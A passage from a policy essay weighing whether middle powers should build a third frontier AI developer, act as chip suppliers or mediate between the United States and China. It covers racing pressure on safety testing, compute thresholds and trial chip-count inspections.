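Forethought also sees benefits in stronger middle powers. If the United States became dominant and its political system failed, the failure would be global. Several strong democracies would provide some insurance against this, and they might also press the United States and China to slow down. But Forethought expects a world with more powers to be more prone to war and extreme competition, and less able to prevent the misuse of technologies such as biological weapons. Middle powers could press for a slowdown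 as suppliers or mediators, without a third frontier developer, but to provide insurance against American dominance they would need to be strong enough to remain independent.

### Assumptions that decide the answer

The case against a third developer depends mainly on how much time a team gains by skipping precautions. An extra competitor gives the others little reason to drop outside testing if it delays a model by two weeks, but much more reason if it delays a model by six months. Developers could provide direct evidence by publishing how long their safety work delayed each release. The case also depends on whether the newcomer would reach second place. A coalition that fell further behind with every model would waste money but put less pressure on the leaders.

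A supplier bloc depends crucially on governments being willing to accept the losses from carrying out a threat. The Dutch negotiations over ASML are evidence against this, though a united European response to the MATCH Act would support it.

Supply penalties and data-centre inspections work best while frontier AI needs scarce chips in large, visible data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The best evidence on whether this is happening is how quickly the computing power needed for a given capability falls, and whether small clusters can match the latest frontier models or only older ones.

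A mediator is useful only if both powers would stop racing once they trusted each other. The American government's stated aim of "global AI dominance" suggests Washington may want to lead even if China stops. China's public behaviour is more consistent with mutual restraint, but its private intentions are harder to judge.

The United States and China would also have to let in outside inspectors. The White House's reported request to keep new American models from Britain's AI Security Institute is a bad sign, since Britain is a close ally. As a trial, both governments could let the same foreign team count the chips at one data centre in each country. This would reveal little about anyone's models, so a refusal would be strong evidence that a wider inspection system is still out of reach.
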